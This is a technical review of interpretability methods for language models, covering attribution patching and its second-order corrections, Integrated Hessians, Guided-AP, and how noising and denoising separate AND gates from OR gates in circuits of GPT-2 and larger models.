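Zhang and Wang illustrate the correction with head L4H11 of GPT-2 small. Its exact effect on IOI is 0.765, which ranks 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This recovers 39% of the missing effect, close to the 36% for the smooth AND gate. The method also flags the head, because its reliability score is 1.32.

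Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, and attribute the underestimate to an interaction between its detection of repeated tokens and the swapped names. But Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head. On sequences of random tokens, L4H11 and L2H2 attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads. The duplicate-token heads are L0H1 and L3H0. Zhang and Wang also swap the labels of L9H9, a name mover, and L10H7, a negative name mover.

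The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but it undermines the explanation. Wang and colleagues found L4H11 by looking for heads that influence the keys of the induction heads, so its output changes where those later heads attend. A saturated softmax in one of those heads could cause the underestimate, and the query-key correction in AtP* doesn't apply to that softmax.

### Second derivatives of the gates

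L4H11 has a large exact effect, so it isn't a masked input in this experiment. For masked inputs, the table compares different ways of building each gate. All values are for noising from (1,1), and the estimates and the exact single patch are for one input.

| Gate | Second derivative, one input | Mixed derivative | First-order estimate | After one correction | Exact single patch | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
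| $ab$ | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $a+b-ab$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU AND | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ReLU OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Smooth AND | −0.656 | −0.656 | −0.066 | −0.394 | −0.987 | −0.993 |
| Smooth OR | −0.00003 | −0.00003 | −0.000003 | −0.00002 | −0.007 | −0.993 |

The only nonzero second derivative of the multilinear gates $ab$ and $a+b-ab$ is the mixed one, which the correction omits. Including the mixed term would give the right joint effect. For $a+b-ab$, the two first-order estimates sum to 0, and the mixed term adds (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1.

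In the ReLU gates, every second derivative is zero at both (1,1) and (0,0), because the function is a straight line on either side of its kink. The correction adds nothing, even where an exact patch would find an effect. In the earlier example $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with $x$ falling from 2 to 0, one step with the correction still gives 0 instead of −1. Five steps give −0.8, because two of the five starting points lie beyond the kink, where the slope is 1. The second derivatives contribute none of this.

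The reliability score doesn't identify masked inputs either. The smooth OR input scores 5.0, almost the same as the smooth AND input, but correcting it changes its estimate only from −0.000003 to −0.00002. The score is a ratio, so an unimportant component that feeds a saturated unit can score as high. When an estimate is exactly zero, Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite in choosing which components to correct. This rule flags both inputs of the ReLU OR gate and every component that connects to nothing, but the correction for each of them is zero.

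Measuring the mixed derivative at the clean run would not solve the problem for smooth gates. The interaction of the smooth AND gate is about +0.98, but its mixed derivative at (1,1) is −0.656. The sign is wrong because the top of the sigmoid bends downwards whether the gate is AND or OR.

### Mixed derivatives along a path

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid relying on one point by averaging second derivatives along a path. Integrated gradients gives each input a score, and that score is itself a function of all the inputs. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to this function to find how much input $j$ contributes to the score of input $i$. For two different inputs with final values $x$ and starting values $x'$, the result is

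$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta\,(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Each input also has a score $\Gamma_{ii}$ for its own contribution, and all the scores together add up to the change in the output.

If both inputs of $ab$ go from 0 to 1, the mixed derivative is always 1 and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{ab}=$ ¼. For $a+b-ab$, it is −¼. Integrated gradients gave every input ½ in both cases, so the sign of the new score supplies the missing information about the gate. Its size is less easy to interpret:

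| Gate | Own score, each input | Mixed score, counted once in each order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | ¼ | +¼ | 1 |
| $a+b-ab$ | ¾ | −¼ | 1 |

The true interaction is +1 for the AND gate $ab$ and −1 for the OR gate, but the mixed scores from Integrated Hessians add up to only +½ and −½. The method assigns the rest to the inputs' own scores, so each input of $ab$ gets an individual score of ¼ even though it can't switch the gate on alone.

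Janizek and colleagues use exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one input is on, to show why the path matters. Their network is saturated at all four combinations of inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when both inputs are on as when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction when both are on, because the path crosses the region where the output changes.

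In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist, so sampling points along the path always gives zero. For the ReLU AND gate, the mixed score would be 0 and all the scores would add up to 0.31 instead of 1. Janizek and colleagues round off the kinks by replacing each ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, without retraining the network. With $\beta=10$, the mixed score is about +0.17 for the AND gate and −0.17 for the OR gate. A larger $\beta$ follows the original network more closely, but it also makes the bend narrower, so the method needs more points to sample it. In their experience, 50 points are often enough and 300 nearly always are.

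They also found redundancy in DistilBERT, a small transformer trained to judge film reviews. Several negative adjectives about the same film interacted positively, because each one had less effect when others were present. An OR gate for a negative verdict behaves this way, with the sign reversed because the metric measures positive sentiment.

Zhang and Wang report that Integrated Hessians estimates single patches less accurately than their method, with an error of 10.15% compared with 2.97% on IOI in GPT-2. They say it weights the second-order term by ¼ instead of the necessary ½. But the full formula for a component's own score also includes a gradient averaged along the path, which supplies the other ¼ when the metric is quadratic. When only that component changes, the full score equals the exact single-patch effect, so their comparison probably left out part of the method.

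The four-output formula for the interaction needs no derivatives, so it works despite kinks. Aghilar and colleagues use the same random replacement values in all four runs so that much of the noise can cancel. But each pair still needs its own joint patch.

### Learning the error from exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, corrects attribution patching without second derivatives. They noticed that on a given prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. A few exact patches can therefore show roughly how far to shift all the other estimates. For one layer of MLP neurons, the method works as follows:

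1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron and sort the neurons by the size of their estimates.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn equally from eight groups that run from the smallest estimates to the largest.
3. Take the median error of this sample.
4. Patch another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

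The comparison method uses the same running time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than this method's by 17.4% on IOI, 26.2% on factual completion and 19.9% on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, it was 13.7% to 17.5% lower.

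The sample has to include neurons with small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

These gains do little to help find overlooked components. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order, except that positive estimates can move relative to negative ones when the ranking is by absolute size. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, one that attribution patching badly underestimates has a 1 in 224 chance of being in the sample of 64.

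Another version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads over 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not be typical.

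The same choice limits what this version can find. For factual completion in Qwen3-8B, only 145 of the 1,152 heads received any exact patches, and the rest kept their original estimates. A head whose estimate is close to zero on every prompt would never receive an exact patch.

Guided-AP would miss masked inputs even with unlimited measurements, because it also aims to estimate the effect of patching one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when a researcher patches many components together.

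### Does the correction cost less than the patch?

A Hessian-vector product for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, about as much compute as five exact patches. Even if all components share the first backward pass, each still needs its own second one, which takes more compute than the exact patch whose result it estimates.

Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The times are for one layer of 14,336 neurons, and the relative error is the total error divided by the total size of the exact effects.

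| Method | Neurons measured or corrected | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0.29 | 1.474% |
| Guided-AP | 256 measured, the rest shifted | 2.69 | 0.952% |
| One second-order correction | 256 | 18.69 | 1.321% |
| Five-step correction | 256 | 169.23 | 1.313% |
| Exact patching | all 14,336 | 125.24 | 0 |

The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching took for the whole layer. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of this gap arises because the exact patches ran in batches of 16, while the Hessian-vector products ran one at a time.

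Guided-AP does not always save time compared with exact patches of the largest estimates. On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the average error below 1%, while exact patches took 16.37 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, exact patches were faster, reaching the same target in 0.43 seconds compared with 1.25 for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

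Zhang and Wang recommend their correction for large models because running integrated gradients on one head at a time would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That estimate assumes ten forward and backward passes for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on every prompt. By the same arithmetic, exact patching would take about 20 GPU-hours, a thirtieth as long. Their correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on four tasks with large models, so it isn't clearly faster than exact patching.

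Correcting only the flagged components doesn't save much computation, although Zhang and Wang report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation. The reliability score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and the correction is half of that term, so once a researcher has computed the score for every component, correcting every estimate takes only an addition.

They also describe a much cheaper calculation, in which one Hessian-vector product covers all the components and each component's correction is its part of the result. But if all the components move together, the part for component $i$ is

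$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes the mixed terms that the definition leaves out. For $a+b-ab$ under noising, this would change each input's estimate from 0 to −½, its Shapley value with the sign reversed. The cheap calculation would therefore reveal these masked inputs, but it would no longer estimate single-patch effects. It would still give zero for a ReLU OR gate and almost nothing for a saturated smooth one. The reported running times for large models suggest that Zhang and Wang computed separate products there, because two backward passes for each of 50 to 200 prompts would not take hours.

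The mixed terms can be much larger than the terms the correction keeps. For each attention head in Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squares of its mixed derivatives with all the other heads, then divided it by the head's own second derivative. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

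## How can AND gates and OR gates be found and told apart?

Noising reveals the inputs of an AND gate and hides those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Chen and colleagues use this difference both to find the gates and to identify them. They run a circuit discovery algorithm once in each direction, keep about the same number of connections each time, and label each connection by where it appears:

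- AND, if only noising finds it
- OR, if only denoising finds it
- additive (their ADDER gate), if both find it

This works with any discovery algorithm and at most doubles the computation. Testing every combination of $N$ components would take $2^N$ runs.

### One gate of each kind

Chen and colleagues illustrate the labels with a small network. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, B1, while A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, B2. C adds B1 and B2 and connects to the output. Suppose all four A components are 1 on the clean run, which gives an output of 2, and 0 on the corrupted run, which gives an output of 0. The table counts noising effects as drops and denoising effects as recoveries, so credit is positive for both.

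| Connection | Drop under noising | Recovery under denoising | Label | Half the sum | Drop minus recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 to B1 | 1 | 0 | AND | ½ | +1 |
| A3 or A4 to B2 | 0 | 1 | OR | ½ | −1 |
| B1 or B2 to C | 1 | 1 | additive | 1 | 0 |

If the network builds its gates from ReLUs, EAP gives exactly these drops and recoveries. Each direction finds four of the six connections, and together they find all six.

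### Adding the scores, or keeping them apart

The column with half the sum contains the scores that integrated gradients would give. To see why, let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's clean and corrupted activations, and let $g$ be the gradient on each unpatched run. The estimated drop and recovery are

$$D = (a-a')\cdot g_{\text{clean}}, \qquad R = (a-a')\cdot g_{\text{corrupted}},$$

so

$$\tfrac12(D+R) = (a-a')\cdot\tfrac12\big(g_{\text{corrupted}}+g_{\text{clean}}\big).$$

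Integrated gradients multiplies the same activation difference by the average gradient along a path between the two runs. The two-point trapezoid rule approximates that average as the mean of the gradients at the two ends, which gives the formula above. The path has to change all the components together so that its ends are the two unpatched runs. The metric also has to be the same in both runs. For example, KL divergence from each run's own output would have a gradient of zero at both ends.

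Hanna and colleagues were therefore using the same scores, up to a factor of two, when they averaged the gradients of the two runs.

Including both ends helps with large gates. EAP-IG with five steps missed a ReLU OR gate with ten inputs, while the two-point estimate gives each of those inputs ½. That is five times the exact integral, but in a search the score only has to be high enough to put the input on the short list.

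The sum restores credit but doesn't show which gate an input belongs to. The difference $D-R$ shows which gate it is, and the size of the difference shows how strong the dependence is. With exact patches, the difference equals the component's interaction with the rest of the model, by the identity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved.

In the EAP formula that Chen and colleagues give for denoising, the activations are subtracted in the opposite order from the one that would estimate the change in the metric. This is harmless because it gives the two scores of an additive connection the same sign. If both scores were signed changes, the connection would get −1 from noising and +1 from denoising, and the sum would be zero.

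### Gates that are flat at both ends

Two gradients are not enough if the gate is saturated on both runs. Each input of the smooth AND gate from earlier has an estimated drop of 0.066 and an estimated recovery of 0.000003. Their average is 0.033, compared with 0.497 from integrated gradients. If the gate's steepness doubles from 10 to 20, the estimated drop falls to 0.0009. Both scores can then fall below the cut-off, so the input gets no label.

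Exact patches solve this, since they don't depend on the slope at either end. Another option is to run integrated gradients along the joint path and keep the two halves separate. For the smooth AND gate, each input gets 0.003 from the half nearer the corrupted run and 0.493 from the half nearer the clean run. For the smooth OR gate, the two numbers are swapped. Keeping the halves separate takes no more passes than ordinary integrated gradients.

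Saturation can also produce a false label. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has only one input, so it can't be a gate. If $x$ is 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, EAP estimates a drop of 0 and a recovery of 2, and the input gets the label OR. Exact patching gives 1 for both. An OR label from EAP can therefore mean that the input is redundant with another component, or only that it has saturated its target.

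### Results in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the method on IOI, Greater-Than and a syntactic agreement task ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves"). They first checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two connections that had the same label and led into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component. The table gives the remaining effect, in KL divergence, and the interaction calculated with the four-output formula.

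| Label | Both connections kept | Only one kept | Neither kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | +0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 or 0.27 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Additive | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | −0.03 |

The effects of single removals mostly repeat the measurements that produced the labels, so the joint removals are better evidence. They fit all three labels closely.

To measure completeness, they removed circuits of equal size from the model and checked how well it still did the task. These are the accuracies on IOI after removing 500 connections, so lower is better:

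| Algorithm | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| EdgePruning | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

EAP improves most, as expected from the tests on toy transformers. With 5,000 connections, its figure falls from 0.29 to 0.09. But most of the improvement in completeness comes from denoising alone, and adding noising contributes at most 0.04 at either size.

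Noising matters more than denoising for faithfulness. Circuits from denoising alone were clearly less faithful than those from noising, while combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising. EAP, whose combined circuits were much more faithful than its noising circuits, was again the exception. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that their circuits are superior without a general gain in faithfulness.

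The gains for EAP don't prove that GPT-2 small contains many OR gates. Adding the two scores also reduces linearisation error, so it could improve circuits even in a network with no masked inputs.

The combined method also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, using both directions lowered the average count by 22 for ACDC, 90 for EdgePruning and 5 for EAP. ACDC and EdgePruning improved more because under noising alone they keep an arbitrary input of each OR gate, which can differ between seeds.

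A small test of a possible application involved removing a model's circuits for giving harmful answers. The model originally reproduced the dataset's answers with 92.7% accuracy. This fell to 29.2% after removing the EAP circuit, 31.4% after removing the EdgePruning circuit, and 13.2% after removing the combined circuit.

### Which heads feed which gates

Chen and colleagues compared the connections that ACDC found on IOI with the known roles of the heads. Inputs labeled AND usually came from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads received input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and name movers received input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. Inputs labeled OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

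We would expect this if AND gates combine different pieces of information and OR gates receive copies of the same piece. However, the evidence comes from reading circuit diagrams for a single task, with no count of exceptions. Additive connections often came from MLP layers and tended to span the most layers, while OR connections spanned the fewest.

Additive gates also had the largest effect on the output. The proportions of the three labels are poor evidence of how common each gate is in the model, because they depended heavily on the algorithm. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of each, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections.

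### Where the labels go wrong

The labels depend on how many connections each direction keeps. If noising keeps 100 and denoising keeps 60, at least 40 connections get the AND label, even in a purely additive network. Chen and colleagues found that the labels separated best when noising kept between 1.03 and 1.12 times as many connections as denoising, so they assume equal numbers.

But if the two lists are the same length, the number of connections labeled AND must equal the number labeled OR, whatever the network contains. If each list has $k$ connections and they share $m$, each label goes to $k-m$ connections.

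Cut-offs also mislabel additive connections. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 in both directions, and a connection has a drop of 0.30 and a recovery of 0.20. It gets the AND label, although its interaction with the rest of the model, $D-R$, is only 0.10. Reporting $D-R$ for each connection, with its uncertainty, avoids this.

A label also doesn't show which inputs belong to the same gate. If a component computes $ab+cd$, all four inputs get the AND label and look like one four-input gate, even though removing $a$ disables only $ab$ and leaves the effect of $cd$ unchanged.

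The method correctly labels plain AND and OR gates of any size. For other gates with more than two inputs, noising and denoising can both miss an input, as with the earlier unit that needs two of its three inputs. They can also both miss inputs to nested gates. Suppose the gate is $a$ AND ($b$ OR $c$), with every input on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising $b$ changes nothing because $c$ is still on, and denoising $b$ changes nothing because $a$ is still off. The same is true of $c$, so the method labels $a$ as AND and misses $b$ and $c$. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output.

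They also mention exclusive-or as a gate that their labels can't capture. Switching one input off from (1,1), or on from (0,0), raises the output from 0 to 1. Tests in both directions detect the connection, so it gets the additive label. The signs would distinguish it from a truly additive connection, because its drop is −1 and its recovery is +1. The name mover L9H6 showed the same pattern of signs in GPT-2 small.

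### Using the labels in larger models

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the labels to choose which neurons to edit in order to remove one ability from a model and keep another. It was tested on two models with 7 billion parameters each. The method turns each gate into a set of logical clauses, and a solver looks for edits that switch off the unwanted circuit and leave the other one working. An OR gate stays on until the edits switch off all its inputs, so if an OR input is mislabelled as AND, the solver could stop too early and leave the unwanted behaviour in place. Additive inputs have no clause of their own, so the solver treats them as OR inputs in the unwanted circuit and as AND inputs in the circuit to be kept.

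Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the labels to Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They turned the circuits for two tasks into clauses and counted the smallest number that conflicted. The circuits changed considerably during training, particularly in the attention layers. Mistral-7B's circuit changed even on a pronoun task that the model already answered with over 85% accuracy. Training only the 800 components in the initial arithmetic circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones.

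Gate labels therefore describe one set of weights, and a researcher would need to compute them again after further training. *Navigating by Old Maps* also compares the three algorithms, but its experiments measure how well the model performs after fine-tuning, not whether the gate labels are correct. On the pronoun task, for example, accuracy was 0.91 with EAP's circuit, 0.88 with ACDC's and 0.84 with EdgePruning's.

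### Confirming a gate with joint patches

To check whether two components form a gate, a researcher can patch each alone and both together, in both directions. Let $Y$ be the metric on the clean run, with subscripts for the components that are noised. Let $Z$ be the metric on the corrupted run, with subscripts for those that are denoised. The pair's interaction around each run is

$$Y - Y_m - Y_n + Y_{mn} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z_{mn} - Z_m - Z_n + Z.$$

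| Components | Drop, one alone | Recovery, one alone | Interaction, clean run | Interaction, corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Two-input OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Two additive inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two inputs of a three-input AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Two inputs of a three-input OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two inputs of a unit that needs two of three | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
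| Two steps in a chain | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Both directions are necessary because each misses some of these cases. The last row also shows why labeling two components as additive isn't enough. Each step in a chain has a full effect in both directions, but the effects aren't additive.

Pair tests also recover the nested gate $a$ AND ($b$ OR $c$). Around the clean run, $b$ and $c$ have an interaction of −1. Around the corrupted run, $a$ has an interaction of +1 with each of $b$ and $c$.

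The logit difference is a better metric for this test than KL divergence. KL divergence is roughly quadratic for small changes, so two independent components that shift the logits equally in the same direction together produce four times the divergence of one. This looks like a positive interaction.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using small differences between prompts to explore and a wide range of differences to confirm a circuit. Closely matched prompts suppress interactions between components, so a pair of components whose effects look additive on such prompts needs another test with prompts that differ more.

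Two components that test positive may not feed the same gate, since they could interact further downstream. Path patching can check this. It works like activation patching, but the patch affects only one chosen later component. If two inputs form a gate at that component, patching only their connections to it should reproduce the interaction.

For $n$ components, the full set of tests takes two unpatched runs, $2n$ single patches and $n(n-1)$ joint patches. The total is $n^2+n+2$ runs for each prompt pair, which is 422 runs for a short list of 20 components, 20,882 for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and about 1.4 million for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL. Testing only pairs that feed the same component would take fewer runs.

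Gradients can narrow the list of pairs further. After patching one component, a single backward pass gives new estimates for all its possible partners, so the number of passes grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$. In the smooth OR gate, noising one input raises the estimated effect of the other from 0.000003 to 0.066. This is still far below the exact effect, which is now 0.987, but the increase is large enough to mark the pair for an exact test.

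### Choosing candidates when the scores are zero

A component that scores zero in one direction may have a large score in the other, so a shortlist should include the highest-scoring components from both. Integrated gradients along the joint path can add inputs that both directions miss, such as those of the two-out-of-three unit. Patching random subsets can also reveal such inputs, though only weakly.

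None of the gradient scores can find a backup that has the same activation on both runs, because its activation difference is zero. Gong and colleagues therefore start from a set $S$ of components that the researcher already knows. They measure the effect of ablating every other component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows:

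$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u).$$

Here $E$ is the average size of the change in the logits, with more weight on changes that affect the output probabilities. For the 141 heads other than the three name movers, this takes 284 evaluations. The change in a head's effect combines its interactions with every subset of $S$. Patching each head jointly with one name mover at a time would take 423 runs and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

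Subtracting a head's original effect makes it easier to identify backup heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed, the ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the backups. Ranking only by the effect after removal scored 0.758, and heads that were important all along also rank highly on that measure. Measuring the growth with AtP* instead of exact ablation scored 0.938, so a gradient method that needs less compute can also find backups if the researcher runs it both with and without the name movers.

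Adding the selected heads to an incomplete IOI circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Gong and colleagues also ran a control with other sets of three heads. This control is worth copying because, if a candidate's effect grows just as much when one of those sets is removed, the candidate is probably responding to general damage.

The method depends on the choice of $S$. If an OR gate has three active inputs and $S$ contains only one, the other two still mask each other and neither input's effect grows. The pattern in GPT-2 small suggests adding heads with the same function to $S$ when looking for redundant inputs.

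To find missing inputs of an AND gate, the researcher instead holds $S$ at its clean values in the corrupted run and looks for components whose recovery grows. In the nested gate, holding $a$ at its clean value raises the recovery of both $b$ and $c$ from 0 to 1.
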